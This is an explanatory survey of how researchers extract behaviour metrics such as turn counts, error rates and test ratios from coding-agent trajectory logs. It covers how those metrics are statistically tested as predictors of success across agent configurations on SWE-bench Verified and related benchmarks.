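# Behaviour metrics as predictors of coding-agent success, and whether they hold across agent configurations

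## Coding agents, their trajectories and the use of proxy metrics

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a programming task in a code repository. The agent searches, reads and edits files, runs commands and processes their output until it submits a change or reaches a limit. The model itself only produces text, which separate software called the framework (often called a scaffold or harness) turns into actions. The framework also supplies the tools the model can call, the prompt that describes the task, the loop that returns each result to the model, and the limits on steps or cost.

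Frameworks differ considerably in their tools, control flow and instructions. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source frameworks and found that they give the model between zero and 37 tools. Seven run mainly on a plain loop of reasoning, action and result. Agentless instead uses a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop, and Moatless Tools searches a tree of candidate solutions. Even frameworks that use ordinary loops can give the model very different instructions. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) counted about 350 characters of instructions in SWE-agent and 5,602 in OpenHands, two frameworks that appear in most studies of agent behaviour.

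A score therefore belongs to a configuration (one framework paired with one language model at fixed settings), not to the model alone. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, on the same set of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early framework built on document retrieval and 28.3% with a framework called CodeR. Settings also matter. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), runs of GPT-5.5 in the same framework averaged 24.2 tool actions at medium reasoning effort and 43.4 at very high effort.

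Each run leaves a log, and the full record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses, in order, is the trajectory. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, write it as a sequence of turns,

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_N⟩, with tᵢ = ⟨θᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ⟩,

where θᵢ is the model's reasoning (if the framework exposes it), aᵢ the action and oᵢ the response. If the action is a command to run the tests, the response is whatever the test program prints. A turn is thus one cycle of model call, action and response, at least in frameworks built as loops. For pipelines such as Agentless, Ma and colleagues count each stage of the pipeline as a turn, so ten turns there and ten turns in SWE-agent are different amounts of work.

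### One run on SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence about agent behaviour comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team released in August 2024. Each task is based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A contributor later fixed the issue and added tests for the fix. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix.

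One of the tasks, django-15863, is to fix a bug in Django, a Python library for building websites. The number-formatting function `floatformat` loses precision on Decimal values, and the human fix changes a single line. Mehtiyev and Assunção traced how SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet handled the task. The agent browsed the codebase to find the relevant code, reproduced the bug, made one edit to the source, ran several rounds of checks and submitted. The run took 37 actions and contained no syntax errors.

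After the agent submits its patch, the benchmark's software applies it to the repository and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before and must still pass, which checks that the patch has not broken something else. These tests can be very small. For an issue about a crash in SymPy, an algebra library, on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), the test calls the same function on the same expression and checks the answer. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a configuration's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

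OpenAI states that the agent does not see the tests, but Ma and colleagues, who collected their trajectories from public submissions to the benchmark, describe the same setting as one of "full test visibility". OpenAI's account is safer to follow because OpenAI helped build the benchmark. The agent in the Django run could execute the project's existing tests and its own scripts, but could not check its patch against the tests that would decide the result.

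Mehtiyev and Assunção compare that run with a second one, which used the same task and framework but the much older GPT-4 as the model. This agent took 36 actions. It found the correct file, edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's test suite and failed. The two runs were almost the same length, but the agents behaved very differently. A single pair of runs with such different models proves nothing about errors in general, but contrasts like this lead people to start counting errors.

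### Why count behaviour when there is a verdict

Error counts, turn counts and the timing of test runs are proxy metrics, which are observable measures used in place of the outcome of interest. That outcome is already available for every run on a benchmark, so the use of proxies there needs to be justified.

Trajectories are useful partly because they help explain why agents fail. Among the 500 tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 with short, single-file fixes that none of the 19 agents they studied could resolve. The outcomes alone show only that the agents failed. The trajectories of the best-performing agents show that the agent had found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, so better search tools would probably not have helped much. The researchers concluded that in most of these cases the agent fixed the symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another.

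Cost is another reason. In the same data, 12.4% of all computation went on the 55 tasks that no agent resolved, and a monitor that recognised failing runs could end them early. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built such a monitor by training small language models on completed runs and their outcomes. The monitor checks a run at the fifth tool step and every third step after that, using the step count and the last three actions with their responses. It ends the run if its estimate of failure crosses a threshold. With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It kept 99.0% of the runs that would have succeeded but stopped only 5.0% of those that would have failed. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, the saving rose to 24.2%, but the monitor stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

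Such monitors may be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs from four configurations, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Predictors that used the early part of a run ranked runs on different tasks somewhat better than the issue text alone allowed, but they did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. The researchers also replayed the runs under fixed token budgets. In 216 of 224 settings, letting a run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than stopping and restarting. This is compatible with the result from Liang and colleagues, who end runs without replacing them. Together, the two results suggest that early stopping can save money on expensive tasks, even though the monitors are poor at predicting whether an individual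 attempt will succeed.

Developers would also like to compare changes to an agent without much computation. Suppose someone rewrites a tool description and wants to know whether the agent has improved. Each run gives one bit, resolved or not. If the resolve rate is near 50% and we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample, the standard error of the score is about 2.2 percentage points (√(0.25/500)), so a full pass through the benchmark can easily miss a two-point improvement. Turn counts and error rates can take many values, so a shift in them may show up in far fewer runs, and developers can read them from the log without a scoring run. These savings are useful only if the shift predicts a change in success.

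The case for proxy metrics is probably strongest where work has no tests. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding assistant that thousands of developers at Meta use daily, where nobody has written hidden tests for each request. A language model flagged misbehaviour in about 29% of almost 43,000 trajectories sampled over five weeks; repeated tool-call failures appeared in 14% and loops in 5%. The team then built a system that sends the agent a corrective message when it detects misbehaviour, and tried it on half of live traffic for 15 days. Tool-call failures, tokens per session and interventions by engineers all fell by statistically significant amounts. None of these measures whether the code is correct. Interventions come closest, since an engineer who does not step in has presumably got something usable, although some may have given up.

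### Predicting, ranking and improving

A proxy metric can be good for one purpose and useless for another. Three uses need separate evidence.

The narrowest use is predicting the outcome of one run. This involves comparing runs of a single configuration to see, for example, whether those with fewer errors resolve their tasks more often. Given the result from Srinivasan and colleagues, even this comparison is ambiguous unless we specify whether the runs are attempts at different tasks or at the same one.

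A metric ranks configurations correctly if the configuration with the better value also has the higher resolve rate. A metric that predicts single runs well may still rank configurations incorrectly. For example, failed runs could contain more errors than successful ones in every configuration, while the configuration with the most errors overall resolves the most tasks because it attempts more repairs.

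Badertdinov and Golubev give direct evidence that configurations can behave very differently and still have similar success rates. They compared 60 pairs of configurations that shared a framework but used different models, with solve rates within one percentage point of each other. On six measures, including the number of actions, the share of exploration and the number of test runs, every pair differed reliably on at least two, and 58 pairs differed on at least three. When the researchers split the runs of a single configuration into random halves, the halves differed reliably on three or more measures in under 1% of splits, so chance does not explain the differences between configurations. Ranking a pair by a measure on which it differs would therefore place one configuration above the other even though their solve rates are almost equal.

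The most demanding use of a behaviour metric is as a target for improvement. Developers change the prompt or tools, or train the model, to move the metric, as the Meta team did with tool-call failures. This helps only if moving the metric also makes the agent succeed more often, which a correlation in old logs cannot establish. For example, a framework could cut its error rate by dropping error messages from the log without improving the code.

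### Whether the direction carries over

All three uses depend on whether higher or lower values of a measure go with success. People often determine this direction from one configuration and then assume it holds for coding agents in general.

In a hypothetical example, a team notices that its agent's runs nearly always fail when more than 40% of turns return an error. It saves money by adding a rule that ends such runs. A second team copies the rule to an agent whose framework makes the model run the tests after every small edit. Failing tests also count as errors there, and the runs that eventually get the fix right often fail many tests along the way, so the copied rule ends runs that would have succeeded.

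Ma and colleagues found that lower error rates were associated with success in 47 configurations and higher error rates in 48. They suggest that differences in workflow explain this split, but have not established it. They advise checking the direction of a rule on the target framework before using it, and setting any numerical threshold afresh. How far this advice should extend to other measures depends on whether each measure predicts success in the same direction when the model or framework changes, which is the central question about all of them.

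### How old the evidence is

The studies that compare many configurations mostly use SWE-bench Verified and models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark suits these comparisons because many different systems have run the same tasks. According to SWE-bench, its leaderboard ranges from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Ma and colleagues gathered 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, using data they accessed in January 2026. To isolate the effect of the framework, they used 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with Claude 4 Sonnet from May 2025. The 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study use models ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

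In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models trained on some of the solutions. The research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the group's own evaluations, now also has the label "Flawed" at the top. Faulty tests and training on solutions both matter for behaviour studies, because researchers validate behaviour metrics by comparing them with the benchmark's verdicts, and unreliable verdicts weaken that validation.

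Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 newer trajectories from a different benchmark, SWE-rebench, with Python tasks dating from January 2025 to May 2026 and models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their results suggest that numbers from older models will not hold unchanged for newer ones. In the same framework, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 tool actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. But they mainly study how behaviour differs between configurations, and much less which behaviours go with success in each. The comparison built on SWE-bench Verified is still the large one that examines whether higher values of a measure go with success or failure across many configurations.

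## How behaviour is counted from trajectory logs

Researchers who study tens of thousands of runs cannot label them by hand, so they write programs that apply fixed rules to the logs. The rules involve many small choices, and two studies can use similar names for measures that count different things. The 47 to 48 split on error rate depends on the pipeline that Ma and colleagues used.

### From raw log to labelled turns

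The program first has to find the turns, which frameworks record in different forms. According to *TrajMark* (2026), SWE-agent uses text actions, OpenHands uses typed events and OpenDev uses structured tool calls. Ma and colleagues needed 45 parsers for their 43 frameworks. Each parser converts JSON, YAML or plain text into the same format, a triple of reasoning, action and response.

Some logs are only partly structured, so parsing them requires guesswork. For AutoCodeRover's logs, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, searched for the names of known tools, then treated the text before each tool call as the agent's reasoning and the text the call returned as the response. Ma and colleagues dropped submissions that recorded only the final patch or that their parsers could not divide into turns, so their sample over-represents frameworks that keep detailed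 logs.

The next step gives each action one of six categories:

- Exploration: searching and reading, for example with `grep`, `cat` or a file viewer
- Modification: changing files, for example with `sed`, `patch` or an editing tool
- Test: running a test program such as pytest or unittest
- Navigation: moving between directories with `cd` or checking the location with `pwd`
- Utility: other known actions, such as `git`, `pip` and submitting the patch
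- Unknown: anything the rules do not recognise

The program compares each action with 97 tool-call patterns and 87 shell command names. A plain `grep` and a framework's own code-search tool therefore both count as Exploration.

The pipeline then uses a separate set of text patterns to search the response for 15 types of error, including failed tests, Python tracebacks, syntax errors and timeouts. Any of these errors makes the turn an error turn, so a failed test and a mistyped command count equally towards the error rate, although they may mean very different things for the run. Finally, the pipeline checks each run's recorded outcome against the SWE-bench leaderboard.

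### The measures on an eight-turn run

In this invented run, an agent repairs a date-parsing function that crashes on empty input.

| Turn | Action | Response | Category | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `grep -rn parse_date src/` | two matching lines | Exploration | no |
| 2 | `cat src/dates.py` | contents of the file | Exploration | no |
| 3 | edit `src/dates.py` | edit applied | Modification | no |
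| 4 | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | one test fails | Test | yes |
| 5 | edit `src/dates.py` | edit applied | Modification | no |
| 6 | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | one test fails | Test | yes |
| 7 | edit `src/dates.py` | edit applied | Modification | no |
| 8 | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | all tests pass | Test | no |

The main measures follow from the last two columns. For the bottom two rows, a "pair" means the labels of two consecutive turns.

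| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count | number of turns; "mean turns" is the average over runs | 8 |
| Error rate | turns with an error ÷ all turns | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Cascade rate | errors with another error in the next three turns ÷ all errors | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Recovery rate | errors with an error-free turn in the next three turns ÷ all errors | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Test ratio | Test actions ÷ all actions | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
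| Exploration ratio | Exploration actions ÷ all actions | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Revisit rate | pairs that already occurred earlier in the run ÷ all pairs | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| Backtrack rate | pairs identical to the pair two places earlier ÷ all pairs from the third onward | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The cascade and recovery rates add up to 1.5 here because the failure in turn 4 counts towards both: turn 5 is free of errors and turn 6 is not. "Recovery" is a generous name, since the edit in turn 5 counts as one just by producing no error message, although the bug is still there. Ma and colleagues define an error cascade as an unbroken run of error turns, but the cascade rate counts any error followed by another within three turns. It therefore reaches 0.50 in this run even though no two errors are adjacent.

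The revisit and backtrack rates measure repetition in how turns are labelled, not whether the agent returns to a file. Ma and colleagues give each turn a state sᵢ that combines the action category, whether the previous turn produced an error, and whether the turn falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. Two consecutive states form a pair, mᵢ = ⟨sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁⟩, so a run of N turns has N − 1 pairs. A pair counts as a revisit if it has occurred before, and as a backtrack if it matches the pair two positions earlier (mᵢ = mᵢ₋₂).

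The values in the table leave out the third part of the state, as Ma and colleagues do in their worked example. Without it, pairs 4 and 6 are both "test, then edit after an error", and pairs 5 and 7 are both "edit after an error, then test". The measure therefore counts the agent's ordinary progress, editing and testing in turn, as going back and forth.

Under the full definition, both rates are zero for this run because the matching pairs fall in different thirds. A backtrack requires four consecutive turns in the same third, which is impossible in a run of fewer than ten turns. Ma and colleagues sort their configurations into groups, and the median run in one group is ten turns long, so many runs in that group cannot contain a backtrack. Longer runs also give the agent more chances to repeat a pair. Any association between these rates and success may therefore be partly due to an association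 between run length and success.

### Other ways to label the same run

Ma and colleagues label the action and the error separately, whereas Mehtiyev and Assunção join them in a single symbol. They have 13 symbols:

- three for locating code (browsing a whole file, reading a chosen part, searching)
- four for patching (a clean edit, an edit with a syntax error, an edit with an import error, a further edit to the same file)
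- four for validation (a passing test, a failing test, a runtime error, a reproduction script)
- one for setting up the environment and one for everything else

In their notation, the invented run becomes a search followed by Lb (browse), P (patch), Vf (failed test), Pr (re-patch), Vf, Pr and Vp (passed test). Unlike a bare error rate, the symbols distinguish an edit that broke the syntax from a test that exposed a remaining bug.

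Badertdinov and Golubev label individual tool calls instead of turns, and give each call four attributes. The first is the primary operation, which has ten values, such as searching, reading a file or running a formal test. The second is the role of the target file, mainly whether it is a test file. The third is the type of change (create, edit, delete or a mixture), and the fourth is the read mode, which separates a direct read from scrolling through a file that is already open. Researchers can use these attributes to tell an agent that repairs the source code from one that rewrites the tests, whereas Ma and colleagues label both actions Modification.

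The schemes also differ in what they count as testing. If an agent writes a short script that reproduces the bug and runs it after each edit, Mehtiyev and Assunção count those runs as validation. Badertdinov and Golubev count only recognised test frameworks, and the examples that Ma and colleagues give for Test are pytest and unittest. An agent that relies on its own scripts could therefore have a high validation share in one study and a low test ratio in another. The rules in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying trajectories as graphs, can label pytest as locating the problem if it runs before an edit and as validation if it runs afterwards.

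A language model can also label behaviour. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool in which a model annotates each turn using a codebook of behaviours. A model can use context that a text pattern ignores, so it can recognise, for example, that a script with an uninformative name is a test. But fixed rules give the same label every time, and the large comparisons across configurations use them.

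### How often the labels are right

Ma and colleagues compared their classifier with manual labels for 500 turns from five frameworks. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was above 0.85. In 122 of the 132 configurations they checked, at most 5% of actions matched no rule and were labelled Unknown. They excluded one configuration, in which 65% of actions were Unknown, from the analyses of action shares.

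These are good results for the action categories, but they cover only five of the 43 frameworks. Ma and colleagues also give no separate accuracy figure for the error patterns, on which the error, cascade and recovery rates all depend. These patterns can match text when nothing has failed, for example when an agent opens a source file that handles the exception `SyntaxError`. The frequency of such false matches is unknown, and it might well be higher in frameworks that print whole files.

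Badertdinov and Golubev tested their parser on 500 tool calls from runs they had not used to develop it. Six language models labelled each call without access to the parser's output. A label became the reference if at least five models chose it.

| Attribute | Parser's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| Read mode | 96.6% |
| Primary operation | 82.4% |
| Role of target file | 77.0% |
| Type of change | 68.8% |

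All four attributes were correct together in 77.5% of cases, but type of change alone was correct in only 68.8%. The two percentages must therefore cover different sets of calls, probably because the researchers scored type of change only where it applied.

The parser's accuracy on ordinary logs may differ from 82.4%. The sample deliberately included many rare operations and ambiguous commands, which probably lowers the figure. Leaving out calls on which the models disagreed probably raises it, and the six models may share mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev also point out that the audit checks only single labels, so it does not validate measures built on sequences, such as repeated failures, where one wrong label can break the sequence.

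The 13 symbols have had less scrutiny. Mehtiyev and Assunção report 18 failures in 9,374 trajectories. These seem to be runs that their rules could not process, so the count gives little idea of how often the rules chose the wrong symbol.

### Differences that come from the counting

Labelling errors that are equally common in every framework mostly add noise. Errors and conventions that vary between frameworks are more serious because they can make two agents look different when they are doing the same work.

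The first problem is that studies define a turn differently. Because a turn can be a model call or a pipeline stage, Ma and colleagues avoid comparing absolute turn counts between loops and pipelines. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, a turn runs from the user's request to the agent's written reply and can contain dozens of tool calls. Iteration limits also affect the count. Bouzenia and Pradel note that RepairAgent stops after 40 iterations while OpenHands allows up to 100, so a difference in average length between them partly reflects those limits.

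Several commands can also share a turn. Suppose the agent in the invented run makes its edits with shell scripts and chains each edit to the test command that follows. The commands and failures are the same, but the run now has five turns instead of eight, so its error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If each turn gets only one category, the test ratio changes from 0.38 to either zero or 0.60, depending on whether the chained turns are labelled as edits or tests. *Graphectory Viewer* splits such chains into separate commands. Badertdinov and Golubev keep the chain as one event but list the operations inside it, and can count more than one test run per event.

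When an agent makes parallel tool calls, the program also has to match each result to its call, which can be difficult. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) describes a rule for logs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends several calls before any results arrive. If there are fewer results than calls, the rule gives the earliest calls an empty output and pairs the others in order. This works if the calls without output came first. If the last of three calls is the one without output, the rule pairs each result with the call after the one that produced it, and an error from a search could be attributed to an edit.

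Edit counts are especially prone to error. In the data of Badertdinov and Golubev, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its recognised edits with the built-in editing tool in a framework similar to SWE-agent, and 92.4% in Claude Code. A program that counted only calls to the editing tool would miss most of the edits in the first framework and few in the second. *Agent Signals*, an unsigned inventory of agent measures, gives the extreme case of a run that changes files without calling the editing tool at all. It proposes comparing the repository with a copy from before the run. This comparison reliably shows which files changed but not when the agent changed them, and any measure of test ordering needs that timing.

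The opposite mistake, counting reads as edits, is also possible. Ma and colleagues list `sed` under Modification. The command can edit files, but `sed -n` is a common way to print selected lines. Badertdinov and Golubev found that it accounted for 6.9% of file reads by Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% by Claude Opus 5 in the same framework. A rule that classified commands by name alone would therefore count more than half of the newer model's reads as edits. Ma and colleagues collected their data before either model appeared, so their results are probably less affected than results from applying such a rule to current logs.

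Comparing successful and failed runs within one configuration removes some of these problems, because the same parser, turn definition and limits apply to both groups. But counting errors can still differ between the groups. For example, if an agent switches to editing with shell scripts mainly on difficult tasks, a counter that misses those edits will undercount more in failed runs, making failure appear to be associated with fewer edits.

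## How a measure is tested against success

After a program has computed measures such as turn count and error rate for every run, researchers can check whether any of them correlates with success. They have to choose which measures to test, express each one's association with success as an effect size, and decide which runs to compare, a choice that can reverse the result.

### Where candidate measures come from

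Some measures come from advice to human programmers. Debugging textbooks, such as Andreas Zeller's *Why Programs Fail* (2009), teach developers to understand code before they change it. The matching measure for an agent is whether it reads any code before its first edit.

Some measures come from studies of a few agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) started from the hypothesis that failed attempts are longer because the agent gets stuck on an unsuccessful path. It counted steps for three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, and failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both versions. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) searched 3,977 runs by eight agents for Python errors and found that runs with many errors succeeded less often. SHEPHERD (Cuadron and colleagues), a study of OpenHands runs with 18 models, described "false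 termination", in which the agent wrongly assumes it has finished.

Researchers can also search the logs for patterns without starting from a hypothesis. Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs from each of three agents, gave each action one of eight labels and counted every sequence of four consecutive labels. They then compared how often the most common sequences occurred in successful and failed runs. Failed runs contained more repetition, such as one attempted fix after another. Bouzenia and Pradel also examined how the agent's reasoning, actions and results related to one another, creating labels as patterns emerged.

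One of these labels, misalignment, marks an action that does not match the agent's stated reasoning. It appeared in 12 of 30 failed runs by an agent called RepairAgent and in one of its 10 successful runs. An open search like this can find behaviour that nobody would have thought to count, but the evidence here is weak. If misalignment were unrelated to success, it would still appear in at most one of the ten successful runs about 8% of the time. The failed runs were also nearly twice as long, so they had more chances to include a misaligned action.

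### Seven yes/no rules

Ma and colleagues used these sources to write seven rules, P1 to P7. Each run either satisfies a rule or does not.

| Rule | A run satisfies it if | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| P1, navigate before modify | the agent explores before its first edit | debugging practice |
| P2, moderate exploration | 30% to 50% of its actions are Exploration | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| P3, short cascades | its longest error cascade is below the median | Chen and colleagues |
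| P4, fast cascade recovery | its first error cascade lasts at most two turns | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| P5, short trajectory | it has fewer turns than the median | Majgaonkar and colleagues |
| P6, low late entropy | its late-stage entropy is below the median | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| P7, test after modify | the agent runs a test at some point after an edit | test-driven development, SHEPHERD |

Late-stage entropy measures the variety of the agent's moves between action categories in the last quarter of the run. It is zero if the agent makes only one kind of move and rises as the agent spreads its moves over more kinds. The eight-turn run in the previous section satisfies P1 and P7 but fails P2, because its exploration ratio is 0.25.

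Some of the rules are only loosely tied to their sources. Ma and colleagues describe P2, P4 and P6 as their own syntheses of earlier findings. For P6, it isn't even clear from the earlier work whether the behaviour should predict success or failure, since an agent that repeats the same moves near the end may be closing in on a fix or may be stuck.

P1 and P7 need no numerical threshold, and the researchers fixed the limits in P2 and P4 by design. For P3, P5 and P6, they used the median as the cutoff for a yes/no rule. They calculated these medians from runs of 33 models on one framework, mini-swe-agent, and applied them to the other frameworks too. If the median were 40 turns, almost every run in a framework that usually finishes in ten would count as short.

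A threshold also discards information. A cut at 40 turns treats runs of 41 and 200 turns the same. The result also depends on where the cut is placed. In data from Chen and colleagues, agents resolved 54.6% of tasks in runs with at least one Python error and 54.4% in runs with none, so a rule of "no errors" would appear useless. But they resolved only 22.6% in runs with more than 20 errors, and a rule of "at most ten errors" would show a clear difference.

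Ma and colleagues repeated their analysis with seven other settings for the length, cascade and entropy thresholds. The results for P6 changed the most. Those for P1 and P7 were stable, but this isn't evidence of robustness because neither rule uses these thresholds.

### The rank-biserial correlation

For measures that stay as numbers, Ma and colleagues use the rank-biserial correlation,

r = 1 − 2U/(n₁n₂),

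where n₁ is the number of resolved runs and n₂ the number of failed ones. To find U, we pair every resolved run with every failed run and count the pairs in which the resolved run has the higher value. A tie counts as half.

Suppose an agent's resolved runs took 10, 14 and 30 turns and its failed runs took 20, 25 and 40. The resolved run of 30 turns is longer than the failed runs of 20 and 25, and the other two resolved runs are shorter than every failed run. So U = 2, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and

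r = 1 − (2 × 2)/9 ≈ 0.56.

We get the same number by subtracting the share of pairs in which the resolved run is longer (2/9) from the share in which the failed run is longer (7/9). Mehtiyev and Assunção calculate this difference, called Cliff's delta.

A positive r means successful runs tend to have lower values. The sign is easy to misread for a measure such as test ratio, where a negative r means the agent tests more in its successful runs.

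Because r depends only on order, it would still be 0.56 if the longest failed run had taken 400 turns instead of 40. This helps when a few runs are extremely long, or when two frameworks count turns in different units. But r does not measure how many turns separate success from failure, and it can miss a relationship that changes direction, because it combines the rise and the fall into one number. In the data from Chen and colleagues, for example, agents did best in runs with one or two errors (58.6% resolved), worse in runs with none, and much worse in runs with many.

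Six runs are also far too few. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are resolved, and four of them give a U of 2 or less, so chance alone would produce an r at least this high 20% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore require at least 20 runs per configuration, with at least five resolved and five failed. Seven of their 126 configurations miss this standard because nearly all or nearly none of their runs succeeded.

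### Cramér's V for yes/no rules

With a yes/no rule, each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it meets the rule and whether it succeeds. Chen and colleagues' counts for Blackbox AI, one of their eight agents, provide an example in which the rule is that the run contains no Python error.

| Blackbox AI | Resolved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied (no error) | a = 124 | b = 47 |
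| Rule not satisfied (at least one error) | c = 190 | d = 119 |

The agent resolved 72.5% of the tasks in runs that satisfied the rule and 61.5% in the rest. Signed Cramér's V puts this difference on a scale from −1 to +1:

V = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)).

For these counts it is 5,826/52,480, or about +0.11. A positive V means that runs satisfying the rule succeed more often.

Another of the eight agents, MarsCode, resolved 130 of 285 tasks in runs without an error and 120 of 215 in runs with one. The same calculation gives a V of about −0.10, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Both effects are small. With 500 runs and no real association, V would fall outside ±0.09 by chance about one time in twenty.

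### Rules that nearly every run satisfies

If every run satisfies a rule, there are no runs without the behaviour to compare with. Both c and d are then zero, so the formula divides by zero and V is undefined.

When nearly every run shows the same behaviour, a few exceptions are enough to calculate V but not to make it informative. Suppose an agent resolves 250 of 500 tasks and explores before editing in all but two runs. V is +0.06 if the two exceptions both failed and −0.06 if they both succeeded. The sign depends entirely on two runs, yet a count of configurations with positive and negative V would give this configuration the same weight as any other.

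This problem is worst for P1. Ma and colleagues could calculate V for it in only 40 of the 126 configurations, compared with roughly 110 for the cascade rules. Most agents presumably look at the code before they edit it, and a pipeline that has to locate the fault first always does. Reading first may be essential, but this cannot be tested from the logs if agents never skip it. The 40 configurations are also a skewed sample, because they include only agents that sometimes edit without looking.

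### Three comparisons

An effect size also depends on which resolved runs we compare with which failed runs. There are three main options:

- **Within-agent:** one agent's resolved and failed runs on different tasks
- **Within-task:** different agents' resolved and failed runs on the same task
- **Repeated-run:** one agent's resolved and failed attempts at the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção give a single algorithm for the within-agent and within-task comparisons, and it works for any measure. They could run both comparisons because their 19 agents had attempted almost all of the same 500 tasks.

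Their Approach A compares runs within each agent. The algorithm splits an agent's runs into resolved and failed, skips the agent if either group has fewer than five, and calculates Cliff's delta and a p-value. It then counts the agents with a significant effect in each direction. However, the test as written is one-sided and detects only higher values in failed runs, so an agent with higher values in resolved runs can never reach significance, although its delta would still show the difference.

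Approach A does not control for task difficulty. An agent fails more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks may also require more reading, editing and testing. A measure can therefore correlate with failure only because it correlates with difficulty. Ma and colleagues calculate all their effect sizes within each agent, and they accept that differences in difficulty could explain some of the disagreement between configurations.

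Approach B is the within-task comparison. It uses the 416 contested tasks, which at least one agent resolved and at least one failed. For each task, the algorithm subtracts the average for the agents that resolved it from the average for those that failed:

Δ(t) = mean(failed runs on t) − mean(resolved runs on t).

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both the size and the sign of each difference, then shows whether the differences tend to be positive or negative across the tasks.

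Approach B controls for task difficulty but not for differences between agents. Because most successes come from strong agents and most failures from weak ones, any behaviour more common in strong agents will correlate with success, whether or not it helps. Approach B also averages raw values from different frameworks, whose turns are not directly comparable.

Researchers need several attempts per agent at each task to compare successes with failures while keeping both agent and task fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção had one run per agent and task, so they could not measure how much an agent varies between attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues had repeated attempts and used the intraclass correlation to measure how far outcomes cluster by task. The correlation is high when attempts at the same task mostly end the same way, which leaves fewer tasks with both successes and failures to compare.

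The behaviour also has to vary between attempts at the same task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats a task but lack a coherent strategy across tasks. A measure might then differ widely between tasks but hardly at all between attempts, which leaves the repeated-run comparison with little variation to use.

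Srinivasan and colleagues also measure only what the agent has done by a fixed number of tokens, and include only runs that are still going at that point. They do this because measures of a finished run can partly reflect the outcome, for example when an agent stops soon after its tests pass. At their main checkpoint of 20,000 tokens, the agent had already run a test command in 87.5% of active runs in their primary dataset, but had made an edit in only 32.8%. A rule such as P7 would be of little use this early, because most runs contain no edit to test.

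Even comparing repeated runs does not establish cause. An early wrong guess might make an attempt both longer and more likely to fail, and then cutting the attempt short would not make it succeed.

### An example in which the comparisons conflict

Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times. To keep the arithmetic simple, each agent's ten runs on a given task have the same length.

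| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 40 turns, 10 of 10 resolved | 60 turns, 5 of 10 resolved |
| Weak agent | 20 turns, 5 of 10 resolved | 45 turns, 0 of 10 resolved |

The three comparisons give these results:

| Comparison | Mean turns, resolved | Mean turns, failed | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the strong agent | 46.7 | 60.0 | +0.67 |
| Within the weak agent | 20.0 | 36.7 | +0.67 |
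| Within the easy task | 33.3 | 20.0 | −0.67 |
| Within the hard task | 60.0 | 50.0 | −0.67 |
| One agent, one task, mixed outcomes | same as failed | same as resolved | 0 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because it takes more turns on the hard task and fails there more often. On each task, however, successful runs are longer because the strong agent takes more turns than the weak one and succeeds more often. Within one agent on one task, length does not predict success. Pooling all 40 runs gives an r of +0.25, which is hard to interpret because it mixes the effects of agent and task.

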